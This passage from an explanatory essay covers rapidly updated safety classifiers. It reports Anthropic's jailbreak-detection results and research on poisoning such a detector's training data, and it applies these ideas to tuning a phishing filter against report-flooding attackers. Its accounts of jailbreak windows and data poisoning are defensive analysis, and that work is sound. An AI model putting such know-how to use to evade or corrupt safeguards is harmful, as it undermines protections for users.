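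Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a later use of the method, as one of the company's defences against people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from people it had asked to attack an earlier system. It trained a detector on variations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

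Testing on later attacks by real people is more realistic than testing on attacks the researchers had modified. But those people weren't responding to the new detector, so the test doesn't show how well it would withstand people who adapt to it. False positives also rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of harmless advanced biology questions. Anthropic thought that more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably correct this.

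Building a new detector took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but releasing it could take days. Anthropic's plan allows 1 to 10 days for adjustments to its classifiers, and weeks or months for attacks that require a new kind of defence. Anthropic expected effective, publicly known jailbreaks that worked on most dangerous questions to be available no more than one day in every five to ten. It considered this acceptable partly because it believed someone building a weapon would need help over weeks or months. A phisher who needs only one password would benefit much more from a single day's access.

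Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, found that poisoning about 1% of such a detector's training data can badly corrupt it.

Rapid Response and Cursor's process therefore need different safeguards. Cursor learns from large numbers of weak signals that nobody checks one by one, so it relies on monitoring and tests of the finished model. Rapid Response learns from a few examples and multiplies their effect, so the operator has to check both the examples and the variations made from them. People can read all the original examples because there are so few.

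As in Rapid Response, the phishing filter's operator could generate variations of a phishing message that a reviewer has confirmed. This might help against phishers who reword their messages after every few hundred deliveries. The operator would have to balance the variations with genuine notices from the companies the phishers imitate.

### Setting the speed

An operator can set the speed of each action separately, beginning with the harm of each kind of error. Let a be the harm of taking the action against a harmless message, and b the harm that the action would prevent if the message were phishing. If p is the probability that the message is phishing, acting is better than waiting when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × a, which means when

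p > a/(a + b)

The harms in this table are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on the action.

| Action | Harm if the message is harmless (a) | Harm prevented if it is phishing (b) | Act when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a warning | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Hold for four hours | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Block until somebody complains | 270 | 30 | 90% |

The operator can estimate p from past cases. If reviewers confirmed the reports on 40% of past messages with a similar number of trusted reports, the system should warn about the next such message and hold it, but not block it indefinitely. The operator should recalculate this share regularly, because it will fall if attackers begin to exploit the rule.

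How fast a report takes effect should also depend on whether the operator can reverse the resulting action. A four-hour hold on an invoice is easy to reverse, but a login code that expires in ten minutes is useless by the time the hold ends, so the system should put a warning on such codes instead of holding them. Releasing a blocked message can expose someone's password, which the operator cannot undo, so "wrongly blocked" reports should trigger a quick review rather than automatic release.

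The operator also has to consider what an attacker would pay to trigger the action wrongly. Suppose that blocking a rival's invoices for a week is worth $1,000 and that accounts cost $2 each. The operator would have to require more than 500 reports to make the attack unprofitable. At a 1% reporting rate, over 50,000 people would be exposed to a real attack before that threshold was reached. If the block can last only four hours, it may be worth just $30 to the attacker, so a threshold of 20 reports is enough and exposes about 2,000 people. In this case, shortening the block protects users better than requiring more reports. The calculation assumes that the attacker loses the accounts after one attack. If each account survives ten attacks, it costs only 20 cents per attack, and a threshold of 20 is far too low.

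How soon reports can be used for retraining depends on how long the operator takes to discover false ones. Retraining once a week doesn't guarantee a week for checking, because a report filed an hour before retraining can be checked for only an hour. If the operator usually needs three days to recognise a group of connected accounts, labels based only on reports should be at least three days old before they enter the training set. A label that a reviewer has confirmed by reading the message doesn't have to wait.
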